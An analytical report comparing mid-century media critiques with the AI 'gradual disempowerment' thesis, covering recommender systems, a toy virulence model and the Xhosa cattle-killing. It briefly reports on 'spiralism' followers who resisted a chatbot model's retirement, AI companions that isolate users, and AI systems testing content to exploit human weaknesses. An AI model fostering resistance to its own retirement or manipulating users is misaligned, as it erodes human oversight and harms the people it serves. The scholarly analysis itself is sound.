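# Culture industry, media and attention critiques compared with AI cultural disempowerment

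## What the comparison is about

Cultural disempowerment is the claim that people will lose influence over culture, and that culture will stop serving them, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over making, selecting and consuming it. A group of AI researchers set out the claim in 2025. Parts of it resemble older criticism of the media. Critics wrote in the 1940s that film studios and radio networks manufactured taste, in the 1970s that broadcasters sold their audiences to advertisers, and in the 1980s that television was turning public life into show business. The question is whether the fear of AI-shaped culture is a new claim or a restatement of these older ones.

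If the claim about AI cultural disempowerment is an old one, the old objections apply to it, and so do the old remedies, such as breaking up media monopolies or paying for content instead of getting it free with advertising. If the claim is new, those remedies could all succeed without solving the problem.

### Four accounts and the causes they name

Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer were German philosophers who wrote about American mass culture from wartime exile in California. In *The Culture Industry* (1944), they describe films, radio and magazines as a single system that turns out standardized goods, and they blame ownership and profit. The industry argued that technology made identical products unavoidable, because a few production centers had to serve millions of customers. Adorno and Horkheimer reply that this leaves out who holds economic power. They attribute the sameness to technology's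 function in the economy, not to "a law of movement in technology as such". They add that film companies themselves depend on the banks, and the biggest broadcaster on the electrical industry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, the book that contains the chapter first came out in a small 1944 edition, and the 1947 version toned down the Marxist vocabulary. Readers of later editions can therefore miss how economic the argument is.

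Neil Postman blamed the form of the medium for the decline of American public debate. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, Postman (1985) reviews other critics' explanations, several of them about capitalism, and grants that they have something to teach before setting them aside. He thinks television shuts out political philosophy much as smoke signals, which are too simple to carry an argument, shut out philosophy in general. Television deals in pictures, so a candidate's looks crowd out the candidate's reasoning. On this view, who owns the station hardly matters. His son Andrew, introducing a later edition, quotes him as saying that *The A-Team* was no threat to public health but *Sesame Street* was. *Sesame Street* ran on non-commercial television, so his objection to it cannot have been about profit.

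Other writers start from the scarcity of attention. The economist Herbert Simon observed in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage. Simon was advising organizations on how to filter the information that reaches their managers, while later writers described how attention is sold. Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, argued that advertisers buy audiences of a predictable size and type, and that the program is only the "free lunch" that brings the audience in. The law professor Tim Wu dates this trade to the 1830s, when Benjamin Day cut the price of the *New York Sun* to a penny and made his readers the product. In a conversation written up in the Shorenstein Center's *Tim Wu* (2016), Wu calls the business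 the "resale of human attention". Smythe distinguished his diagnosis from existing ones, faulting Adorno for treating messages as the product and Marshall McLuhan, the media theorist whom Postman followed, for focusing on the medium.

The AI researchers blame the replacement of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reason that ideas and practices have always needed people to store them and pass them on, which kept culture loosely tied to human interests. The printing press and the video camera changed how people made and spread culture, but people remained indispensable. AI, they argue, is the first technology that could gradually take over every role human thinking plays in culture. They argue that competition is enough to cause this, even without a greedy owner or a scheming machine, because anyone who resists replacing people loses ground to competitors.

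All four causes can operate at once. A company that sells advertising on a feed of AI-generated videos has owners who want a profit, a medium with its own form, an audience to sell to advertisers, and almost no employees who make videos. A critic of the feed could cite any of the four accounts. Because the complaints overlap so much, we have to compare the causes to find out whether the AI account adds anything.

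The accounts also differ in how much they cover. Kulveit and colleagues take culture to include "beliefs, practices, values, and all forms of art and media". Adorno and Horkheimer write mostly about entertainment, and Postman about public discourse in politics, news, religion and education. The comparison is strongest for art and media, which all of them discuss, and weaker for something like family customs.

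### Recommenders, generative models and training data

Two kinds of AI system matter here, and both learn from examples. In AI, a model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by running software that adjusts those numbers until the model's output fits a large collection of examples, called the training data.

A recommender system ranks existing works for a particular person. Its training data are records of behavior, such as who clicked, who kept watching and who came back the next day. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls these algorithms the engine of Facebook and YouTube in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, and TikTok is an almost purely algorithmic platform. One common method, which *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes, gives every user and every item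 a short list of numbers inferred from past behavior. The predicted score for a user *u* and an item *i* is the inner product of the two lists:

score(*u*, *i*) = *u*₁*i*₁ + *u*₂*i*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*i*ₙ

Suppose each list has two entries, which happen to track a taste for comedy and a taste for politics. In a real system the entries carry no labels. A user with the list (0.9, 0.1) gets a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 for a comedy sketch with the list (0.8, 0.3), and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a recorded debate with the list (0.2, 0.9). The sketch goes to the top of the feed, though no editor has watched either video. *Recommended Selves* (2026) explains more simply that most social media recommenders estimate how similar users engaged with similar posts.

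On social media, the score usually predicts engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, watch time and return visits. Companies have a commercial reason to choose engagement because, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, these figures represent the attention a platform can sell to advertisers. Engagement also serves as a rough proxy for what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that rapid clicks mostly record quick emotional reactions, so a model that learns from them learns what people react to more than what they would choose after some thought.

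A generative model produces new works. A language model, the type behind chatbots, takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. It learns from a vast body of writing, almost all of which was by people until recently. Image models learn similarly from pictures. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an image model that produced hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair in seconds.

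Curation is choosing and ranking existing works, whether by an editor or an algorithm, while generation is making new ones with a model. A recommender can make a song famous or obscure, but it can't write one. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats generative AI as a further step because it combines automatic filtering with automatic creation.

### The stages of a cultural system

A songwriter makes a song, and a record label, radio programmer or recommender selects it from thousands of others. People consume it by listening. The results then affect what gets made next, as the label looks at the sales figures, other musicians borrow the chorus, and a teenager who grew up on the song starts writing songs.

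This report treats making, selecting, consuming and feeding back as the stages of a cultural system. Researchers who study culture as an evolving system more often speak of creation, transmission and selection, and *The dynamics of cultural systems* raises the possibility that AI will increasingly mediate all three in a loop. Consumption is a separate stage here because that is where the AI account differs most from earlier critiques. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to be the audience for a growing share of culture, with human creators catering to them. For Adorno and Horkheimer, the problem starts in making, where a production team plans the audience's reactions in advance. Smythe and Wu focus mostly on selection, because whoever sells attention will pick whatever draws a crowd. Postman focuses on the channel through which people consume culture.

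Feedback loops between media and their audiences existed before AI, so a loop alone does not make the AI account new. Adorno and Horkheimer describe a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need", in which the industry shapes what people want and then uses those wants to justify itself. Smythe notes that a whole trade, led by the A.C. Nielsen company, existed to measure audiences for advertisers.

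The loop may take a different route with AI. When a model's output ends up in the training data of later models, works can influence future works without passing through a listener or a reader. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture, because the same systems that measure a culture can also produce more of it. They think that as models get better at describing a culture's current state, they get worse at forecasting its future, because the models themselves now help change it. They liken this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. If they are right, anyone forecasting the future of AI-shaped culture, including people who forecast disempowerment, should be less confident than Postman was about television.

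### What counts as human interests

Claiming that culture has drifted away from human interests requires some idea of what those interests are. People in this debate use at least three standards, often without saying which. Culture might serve people when it gives them what they choose, when it gives them what they endorse on reflection, or when it makes their lives go well, whatever they choose or endorse.

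Suppose a woman sees a scornful post by a supporter of the party she votes against, clicks on it and reads every reply. The feed has served her by the standard of choice, but if she says the next morning that she would rather not have seen the post, it has failed her by the standard of reflection. Now suppose the post also contained an important fact that her own side never mentions, and she votes more wisely because of it. Then the post may have been good for her by the standard of a life that goes well, for a reason unrelated to her clicking on it.

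Something close to this turns up in research on Twitter. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it also risked reinforcing echo chambers, where people hear mostly from their own side. A feed that people say they prefer could therefore still be bad for them. (Stated preferences are also only an approximation to reflection. People can answer a survey as hastily as they click.)

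Adorno, Horkheimer and Postman all hold that people like what harms them, so they cannot base their case on people's choices. Adorno and Horkheimer call the public's approval "a part of the system and not an excuse for it". Postman takes the fear that "what we love will ruin us" from Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World*.

Kulveit and colleagues are harder to classify. They define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, but when they reach culture, they concede that it shapes what people want and turn to human welfare instead. Their abstracts also differ. The abstract of *Gradual Disempowerment* refers to aligning societal systems with "human interests", while the same sentence in *Position*, the conference version (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), has "human preferences". The difference matters for a case like an AI companion that people adore but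 that slowly isolates them from their friends. It would satisfy what they want and damage their welfare, so whether it counts as evidence of disempowerment depends on whether the standard is preferences or interests.

### A test for novelty

A claim about AI and culture counts as new if it includes both a cause missing from the older accounts and a prediction they do not make. Without the prediction, a writer could replace "television" with "AI" in an old argument and call the result a new cause, without facing any evidence that might distinguish the two. Requiring a new cause excludes predictions that any of the older critics could have made, such as more hours on screens or more formulaic films. This test assesses only whether a claim is new, not whether it is true.

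Some claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* are closer to the older critiques than others. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Applied to a feed funded by advertising, this is the attention critics' argument with a more effective means of capturing attention. Wu had already said that markets for attention run toward "the most lurid, outrageous, attention-getting content". AI could make the harm much larger, which would be reason enough to worry, but the cause and the signs to look for are the same.

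Their claim about replacement does better. They argue that as culture relies less on people, people lose their means of steering it. None of the older critics named that cause, because they all assumed a human audience. Studios needed ticket buyers, television needed viewers, and advertisers needed shoppers. To pass the rest of the test, the claim must yield a prediction that people could check. One candidate is a style or belief that spreads because AI systems easily reproduce it and persists even though hardly any people want it. Adorno and Horkheimer would have had no reason to expect this, since no studio could sell tickets to it, and neither would Smythe, since it would gather no audience to sell.

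## How culture could stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues think culture has stayed useful to people because it needed them, and they expect it to drift once it no longer does. The argument comes from the study of cultural evolution. Any idea, practice or work exists in many versions, which they call cultural variants. People copy some variants more than others, and the copies are faithful enough for the popular ones to accumulate. Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's two lead authors, uses Black Forest cake as an example in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), a post based on a talk. Recipes spread if the cake tastes good and, since Instagram, if it photographs well. Without anyone planning it, recipes are also kept short and safe, because people have to remember them and survive to bake again.

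### What human hosts did for culture

A host is whoever or whatever stores a variant and passes it on. Kulveit and colleagues think that because culture relied on human hosts, useful variants such as craft skills, money and ways of settling disputes tended to spread, since the communities that used them did well. They think this reliance also limited how harmful a lasting variant could be. Some harmful variants spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses and others by coercion, but a custom that ruined its community usually disappeared when that community lost out to others. Most of the harmful customs that survived also gave their followers something in return.

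Kulveit and colleagues compare this to natural selection, which does not aim at animal welfare but still produced pain that warns of injury and pleasure in eating. They add that people can steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and content moderation. Their argument does not require culture to have been good. They acknowledge that ideologies have led people to commit genocide, and claim only that even those ideologies needed enough living, functioning people to keep them going.

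### How AI could take over the human roles

Culture could stop depending on people without anyone deciding that it should. People want more affection and patience than others can give them, and AI companions can provide both endlessly. AI tutors and therapists can serve far more people than human ones, which makes them attractive even where each conversation is worse. AI songs and stories are cheap and can suit one listener's taste, so they find an audience before they match the best human work. Once enough conversation and entertainment runs through AI, anyone who avoids it loses touch with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues imagine parts of culture that people could reach only through an AI, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the legal system. They also expect societies to be slow to recognize the risks. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive games, and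 they have had little practice with deepfakes or enchanting digital partners.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Complete replacement of people does depend on that assumption, but the pressures to adopt AI depend on it much less, since AI companions and cheap AI songs already exist.

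Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, divides the takeover into three displacements. In the displacement of production, AI-made works win on price and personalization, and human makers lose income and reach. In the displacement of selection, algorithms decide which ideas and works reach which people, who go on consuming culture but have little say over what spreads. In the displacement of participation, AI systems replace people as conversation partners, meaning the friends, mentors and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. (Sahoo calls the whole process memetic capture and holds that it conceals itself from the people it affects.)

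Sahoo considers the loss of human conversation partners the most profound change, and writes that it severs the link between culture and human experience. That goes too far, because a woman who talks to a chatbot still brings her own life to the conversation and can repeat what she heard to her sister. But the category does include cases that a count of AI-made works would miss, such as a person who reads only human novelists but forms every opinion of them by talking to a machine. Sahoo proposes that regulators track all of this with an index, a weighted sum that includes the share of widely consumed works made mainly by people, the share of curation decisions made by people, and how much people interact with each other compared with AI.

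AI has replaced people least as the audience for culture. Kulveit and colleagues foresee AI systems increasingly communicating with one another, and bots already have their own social network, Moltbook. But the literary scholar Ted Underwood writes in *social effects of machine learning* that he has mostly met AI agents on Bluesky, a human network where every post is public. The agents there take part in culture, but they perform for a human audience, and Underwood treats the discomfort they cause as a theatrical problem.

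### Changes in what spreads and how fast

Once AI systems store, choose and pass on cultural variants, they affect which variants succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect variants to have an advantage if AI systems can easily understand them, easily transmit them or benefit from them. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile chatbot persona that later models from other companies also slip into easily. *Cognition spaces* (2026) makes a similar argument about memes (cultural variants) and suggests that selection might come to act on a person and an AI as a pair. A variant could then spread because it made the pair successful, regardless of its effect on the person's own judgment.

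Guilbeault and colleagues think that AI systems explore and transmit ideas differently enough from people to give culture new evolutionary dynamics, as well as speeding up the old ones. They also cite a more modest view from Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, who argue that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press more than they resemble minds. Unlike Guilbeault and colleagues' conclusion, that argument might suggest that AI is one more tool with which people pass on their culture.

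Kulveit and colleagues treat faster cultural change as a separate danger. Companies already show different versions of a page to different users and keep whichever holds attention best. AI could generate and test far more versions of web pages, conspiracy theories and moral crusades, and so find human weaknesses faster. Customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests could vanish before anyone understood what they were for. All of this could happen with an entirely human audience, whereas the change in selection requires AI hosts.

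"Gradual Disempowerment," by Kulveit and colleagues, describes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, human culture may flourish more than ever but become a small part of culture as a whole. The paper compares this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider reach than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. AI would make most works, still largely for people, and human creators would fill niches or direct AI systems. The paper does not treat this as obviously bad in itself, though it would leave people less able to correct a harmful turn. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer benefit from culture at all. They may be unable to understand it, or they may become a resource in cultural battles between networks of AI systems. The relative outcome can become the absolute one only if the old limit on harm fails.

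### The Xhosa prophecy and the biology of virulence

Kulveit illustrates the limit with an episode from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. An epidemic was already killing cattle, which made the prophecy easier to believe. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa slaughtered about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. He says the belief died with the community it destroyed, and as far as he can tell nobody holds it now.

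He explains this with an idea from epidemiology. Virulence is the harm that a parasite does to its host. A parasite that multiplies faster is more likely to infect the next person, but it also kills its host sooner and so has less time to spread. As *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* explains, a pathogen that confines its host to bed loses out to milder mutants whose hosts are up and about. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, express the trade-off through the number of new infections that one infected host causes:

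R₀ = β*S* / (μ + ν + γ)

Here β is the transmission rate, *S* is the density of people who can still catch the disease, μ is the death rate from other causes, ν is the extra death rate from the disease (its virulence), and γ is the recovery rate. If greater virulence brings faster transmission, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow, and the parasite may do best at an intermediate level of virulence.

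Whether it does depends on the shape of the trade-off. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021) write in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* that selection favors intermediate virulence when each increase in virulence adds less transmission than the last. If transmission rises linearly with virulence, selection favors the highest possible virulence. Evidence for the trade-off is mixed. Cressler and colleagues found surprisingly few demonstrations of it, while Visher and colleagues list support from malaria, HIV and a rabbit virus, among others.

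Kulveit next draws an analogy with parasites that jump between species. If a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, its survival does not depend on the second species, so selection does not limit the harm it does there. In the analogy, AI systems are the main host and people are the occasional one. Real spillovers partly fit this argument. Visher and colleagues report that the virulence of a new human virus reflects its history in its previous host. Viruses from bats tend to be deadly to people and spread poorly among them, while those from primates, our closer relatives, tend to be milder. Virulence after a jump therefore varies widely and is not guaranteed to be high.

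A commenter replying to Kulveit's post asks how AI differs from writing, which already lets an idea outlive everyone who believes it. Parasites offer a useful comparison. A parasite that survives for a long time outside the body can be deadlier because it can wait for its next host, an idea biologists call the Curse of the Pharaoh. Cressler and colleagues describe a comparison of 16 human respiratory parasites in which the longer-lasting ones, such as smallpox, tended to kill more of the people they infected. But they warn that these predictions may not hold for parasites that can also grow outside the host, rather than just survive there. A book is like a parasite that only survives, since it does nothing until someone opens it. An AI system can copy and alter ideas and choose among the variants without a reader, which is closer to growth outside the host.

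### A small model of the missing limit

The following model is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers do not measure any real culture. Let *v* be the harm that a variant does, expressed as the extra yearly death rate among the people who carry it, and let μ be their death rate from everything else. A carrier passes on *k*√*v* copies a year and lasts 1/(μ + *v*) years on average. The square root gives harm diminishing returns. The number of copies that a carrier leaves is therefore

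*k*√*v* / (μ + *v*)

This peaks at *v* = μ. With *k* = 1 and μ = 0.02, a harmless variant would keep its carriers for 50 years on average, and the most successful variant would keep them for 25. Past the peak, more carriers are lost to extra harm than are gained from it.

Now add copies that spread through AI systems, which keep running whether or not the human carriers die. If harm helps a variant spread there too, the total becomes

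*k*√*v* / (μ + *v*) + *a*√*v*

where *a* is the strength of the AI channel. The total rises with harm wherever *a* is greater than *k*(*v* − μ)/(μ + *v*)². That expression reaches its maximum at *v* = 3μ, where it equals *k*/(8μ). Once *a* exceeds *k*/(8μ), which is 6.25 with these numbers, the total rises all the way and the peak at bounded harm is gone. The last column of the table shows a different case, in which AI systems make five copies of every variant however harmful it is.

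| Harm *v* | Average years as a carrier | People only | With AI channel, *a* = 3 | With AI channel, *a* = 7 | With 5 AI copies at any level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 40 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 10.6 | 5.7 |

In this model, if AIs copy harmful variants more, the peak can disappear while people still do most of the copying. At the threshold of 6.25, people make four-fifths of the copies of a variant at the old peak. Kulveit, by contrast, describes a culture that spreads primarily between AIs.

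The risk is different when the channel is weaker (*a* = 3). The total still peaks near *v* = 0.026 and then dips, but it later climbs again and passes the earlier peak at about *v* = 1. A variant that changed in small steps would stay near the first peak, because each step into the dip would reduce its number of copies. A system that tested thousands of very different variants might find one beyond the dip, which strengthens Kulveit and colleagues' point about speed.

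The result depends heavily on the term *a*√*v*, which grows without limit. If the AI channel leveled off, a peak would return at some higher level of harm. The term also relies on the assumption that AI systems need nobody to look after them. Another reply to the post notes that humans still maintain the hardware and make the replacement parts. As long as that is true, a belief that killed enough people would eventually shut down its AI hosts too.

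### Indifferent or hostile

One commenter objects that Kulveit's argument also implies something false. Most of the world's ideas can spread without Xhosa people, so by the same logic the world's culture should have become as incompatible as possible with Xhosa survival. A second commenter asks why culture wouldn't just be indifferent to people's survival, since a cultural variant's ability to spread without people is no reason to expect it to harm them.

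The last column of the table supports the second commenter. When copying through the AI channel doesn't depend on harm, the most successful variant is still the one at *v* = 0.02, and nothing pushes culture toward greater harm. But there is no longer a limit on how harmful a variant can be and still persist. Through people alone, a variant with *v* = 2 leaves 0.7 copies of itself, so each generation is smaller than the last and the variant dies out. With five AI copies added, it leaves 5.7 and persists. Culture could therefore contain lethal variants even though selection didn't favor them. The harm to people would be accidental, and its frequency would depend on how many strange variants AI systems produced.

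Culture can become hostile only if harming people helps a variant spread through AI. The same condition applies to parasites that can grow both inside and outside a host. Cressler and colleagues write that the evolution of virulence in these parasites depends on whether growth inside the host is linked to growth outside it. In one experiment they cite, adapting to predators outside the host made the parasite less virulent, and in another, starvation outside the host made it more virulent.

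Kulveit thinks the most likely danger is a cultural variant that persuades people to pour resources into spreading it through AI, so that the money and time they lose go into making more copies. In a reply, he gives possible examples, including the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and ideologies that claim to have solved morality and ask people to make sacrifices for it. Another commenter suggests that "spiralism" already works this way. Its followers, who took it up through chatbots, help AIs communicate online and resisted the retirement of the model GPT-4o. The example fits, but the commenter doesn't say how many people are involved or how much they lost.

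A skeptic in the same discussion points out that social media platforms also spread ideas whether or not their believers are sane or powerful, and that the results have been bad but not catastrophic. The skeptic guesses that the catastrophic version has about a 10 percent chance of happening if people have trustworthy AI advisers. Social media is an imperfect test because people still write and read most of what it spreads, but it gives some reason to expect mild versions of the problem before extreme ones.

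### Did failing communities keep culture in check?

The historical half of the argument relies on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution. They argue that reward and punishment can sustain almost any norm. If everyone punishes people who do not do X, people are better off doing X, even if X is ruinous. Different groups therefore settle on different norms, good and bad, and competition between groups favors the good ones. Kulveit and colleagues assume that this process, called cultural group selection, removed the worst variants.

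Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that some groups have clearly outcompeted others, as when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, but doubts that such competition explains most norms. A trait that spreads through conflict between groups probably needs 500 years or more. The losers often join the winners instead of dying, just as the employees of a failed company find other jobs, so a culture can fail while its people survive. Smith also finds little evidence that people blindly copy the majority, which would help keep groups distinct. *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which such copying undermines helpful behavior.

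Smith thinks people more often repair their own norms. In the 1970s, fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, were exhausting their fish stocks. After a decade of trial and error, and without first being defeated by a rival village, they settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch. Alanya is one small, successful case, and Smith admits that the historical evidence is fragmentary.

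Other critics reject the evolutionary framing. Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, argues that leaders and innovators design beliefs for a purpose, whereas natural selection works on random copying errors. He concludes that group selection is a loose metaphor that adds little to what people already call history. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports a related objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, that people learn from many others at once, so a cultural trait has no clear parent and no line of descent for selection to act on. These objections are a good reason not to take formulas like the one above literally. They matter less for the basic limit, because a belief that kills everyone who holds it will end even if that doesn't count as selection.

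The Xhosa did not die out. A commenter on Kulveit's post, citing Google, puts their number today at between 9.2 and 9.6 million. The survivors could have kept the prophecy and taught it to their children. They more likely gave it up because it had made a definite promise and the ancestors did not come. If so, the episode resembles Alanya more than group selection, since people saw that a belief had failed them and dropped it.

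Selection that takes 500 years would be too slow to stop a harmful AI-made ideology, so losing it would matter little. The more important protection is people's ability to notice harm and change course, which is much faster but requires them to see the damage and have some say in what spreads next. One commenter observes that people can avoid a belief after watching another group suffer from it, but not if everyone adopts it at once or its harms come much later. If AI displaced people in selecting culture and as conversation partners, as Sahoo describes, it would weaken this protection directly, because people use both selection and conversation to find out that something has gone wrong and to persuade one another to stop.

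## Standardized culture and the appearance of choice

Adorno and Horkheimer thought that American audiences of the 1940s had already lost most of their influence over which films and songs spread, because the companies that made them also shaped the audiences' taste.

In their drafts, Horkheimer and Adorno called the culture industry "mass culture". Adorno explains in *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, an essay from the 1960s, that they dropped the phrase because defenders of the business could take it to mean a culture that arises spontaneously from the masses, like a modern folk art. The term "culture industry" puts the emphasis on the companies, which treat customers as objects of calculation. He adds that readers shouldn't take "industry" too literally. It refers to the standardization of the product, as with the Western, and to efficient distribution, but not strictly to how people make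 the works.

### How supply creates its own demand

The account starts with ownership. In 1937, before he moved to America, Adorno told the critic Walter Benjamin that he wanted to study "mass art in monopoly capitalism", according to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*. Germany already had an example in Alfred Hugenberg, a right-wing politician who had built a communications empire. In America, Adorno and Horkheimer pointed to the price of advertising. Only companies that could pay what advertising agencies and radio networks charged, or that had the backing of banks and industry, could reach the public as sellers. The money ended up with the same large firms, so they hardly needed to compete with outsiders.

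Such companies avoid risk by repeating what has already sold. Film producers, for example, distrust any script that isn't based on a bestseller. The result is standardization, in which works follow a fixed scheme and their details are interchangeable. The audience can tell from the opening of a film who will be rewarded, punished or forgotten. The hero's brief disgrace and his defiance of the spoiled heiress are ready-made parts that a writer could use in another film.

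The industry also sorts its customers. It makes A films and B films, and stories for magazines in different price ranges, and its researchers divide the public by income into red, green and blue areas on a chart. Everyone gets a product labeled for their type. Adorno and Horkheimer think these differences are mostly superficial, and compare the rivalry between Warner Brothers and Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer to the one between Chrysler and General Motors.

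Adorno and Horkheimer argue that audiences could choose only from what the studios offered, after years of similar films had taught them what to expect. Ticket sales seem to prove that the public wanted these films, but the industry had helped form that demand. In their words, it "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired". They don't claim that demand has stopped mattering, and they note that the film industry expanded before the First World War by deliberately following the box office.

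### The 32-bar song

*On Popular Music*, a 1941 essay Adorno wrote with the help of George Simpson, develops the argument for hit songs. The best-known rule was that the chorus had 32 bars and the melody stayed within an octave and one note. The types of song were also standard, such as mother songs, nonsense songs and laments for a lost girl. The harmony at the beginning and end of each part followed the scheme too, so the song led back to something familiar whatever happened in between.

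Beethoven used standard forms too. The scherzo of his Fifth Symphony borrows the plan of a minuet, in which a minor section gives way to a major one and then returns. In an ordinary minuet, the section returns only because the form requires it. Beethoven scores the return so differently that it sounds like a shadow of the first section, and the haunted feeling lifts only when the finale arrives. The return gets its meaning from its place in the whole piece. Adorno claims that in a hit song, a listener could replace the start of the chorus with the start of countless other choruses and lose nothing.

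He therefore does not criticize popular songs for being simple. He says that jazz arrangements had more complicated rhythms than the early Viennese classics, and that the songwriters of Tin Pan Alley, New York's song-publishing business, used more chords. In his view the extra chords were decoration, and listeners heard the simple scheme through them.

The rules of popular songwriting began with imitation. When a song succeeded, hundreds of imitations followed, and standards emerged from the competition. Large agencies then took over those standards and refused to promote songs that broke them, and the rules became "frozen". Production costs can't explain why songs were standardized. Carmakers save money by making identical parts, but songwriting was still a handicraft, so a song that ignored the 32-bar rule would have cost no more to write.

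A song had to catch the listener's attention and still sound natural, which for most Americans meant sounding like the nursery rhymes and hymns they grew up with. Adorno thinks the industry met both demands through pseudo-individualization, giving standardized products the appearance of variety and free choice. His main example is jazz improvisation. A player could decorate the break, a short solo passage, but the underlying harmony was fixed, so the break "can be nothing other than a disguised cadence" (a cadence is the series of chords that closes a phrase). He sees the choice between bands the same way. Fans of Benny Goodman and Guy Lombardo could tell the two apart at once, but he thinks their material was basically identical. He compares popular music to a "multiple-choice questionnaire" on which listeners cross out what they dislike.

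The jazz example is the weakest part of the essay. Morgan explains in *Adorno and the political economy of communication* that the jazz Adorno knew was mostly commercial Tin Pan Alley songs and German dance music, which mixed foxtrots with military marches. Adorno didn't change his mind when he later heard of the great jazz musicians. Evidence from commercial dance bands may support a claim about commercial dance music, but it can't support one about all improvisation.

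### Why the machines are not to blame

Adorno and Horkheimer blame the economic use of technology, not technology itself, and the step from the telephone to the radio best illustrates why. Both carry voices over long distances. The telephone allows each subscriber to speak, but radio turned everyone into listeners to the same programs, with no "machinery of rejoinder", because the companies that ran it wanted an audience rather than millions of speakers. Amateurs could broadcast only on the margins.

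Their comparison between countries supports the same point. Before the Nazis took power, German states and cities paid for theaters, orchestras and museums, as princes had done before them, which gave artists some protection from the market. If technology alone produced sameness, public money would have made little difference. *The Man, The Artist, The Machine* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation that draws on Adorno and Horkheimer, also avoids treating AI as a force in itself. It interprets the public's habit of describing AI as either savior or destroyer as a symptom of older contradictions in how people relate to technology.

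In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), their colleague Herbert Marcuse called the wants that the system creates "false needs". Powerful interests impose these needs, which keep people working and content, and a need can be false even if satisfying it is pleasant. He thought individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which needs are true, but that they were not yet free enough to judge. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) draws on his related critique of technology to argue that generative AI can impose standard methods on creative work that depends on context and collaboration.

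### Personalized feeds

A personalized feed replaces the three colored areas on the chart with a separate prediction for every user. Hesmondhalgh (2025), in *Subjectivity culture and the datafication of music*, traces the practice back to the market research of the early twentieth century, though platforms now depend on user data far more than studios did. Carrasco-Campos (2025), in *Capitalismo de plataformas y cultura administrada*, calls the result an algorithmic culture industry. He considers genres and formats thoroughly alike and argues that variety now lies in which content each user is shown. Following the media theorist Christian Fuchs, he says that platforms personalize users for the market more than they personalize content for users.

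Jha and coauthors extend this to people who post their own work. They argue that creators who need to be visible copy whatever is already doing well, and so reproduce the standard patterns without pay. They conclude that platforms confirm Adorno's critique, but like Carrasco-Campos they argue from theory and do not measure how similar the songs or videos are. Such measurements matter because ranking does not standardize works by itself, and a recommender could send a thousand people a thousand very different films. The thesis holds only if creators respond to the ranking by making their works more alike.

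### Prompted images

Image generators fit the thesis better, because all the options come from one model. In *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI*, Philipsen (2025) describes asking Midjourney for a picture of scholars gathered at a conference in Iceland. It returned four pictures, as it does by default, and she could refine one, reject them all or write a new prompt. The four were fairly similar and reflected a narrow idea of what scholars look like. Her choice closely resembles Adorno's questionnaire, except that nobody had written the answers in advance.

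Philipsen also gives a reason to resist the comparison. A user starts with a picture in mind, puts it into words and then compares it with the result, which may surprise or annoy them. She thinks this can lead to real aesthetic experience. In Adorno's account, the radio listener had much less to do, because a standardized song could be followed without effort.

The same balance between novelty and familiarity appears in AI images. In *Platform Realism*, Meyer notes that many popular AI images combine things that don't belong together, such as the Pope and a puffy Balenciaga jacket. The combination is surprising, but viewers immediately recognize every part of it. Meyer argues that image generators are built to produce pictures that match their labels and look like pictures people already know. A model asked for a sunny park produces a generic park that never existed.

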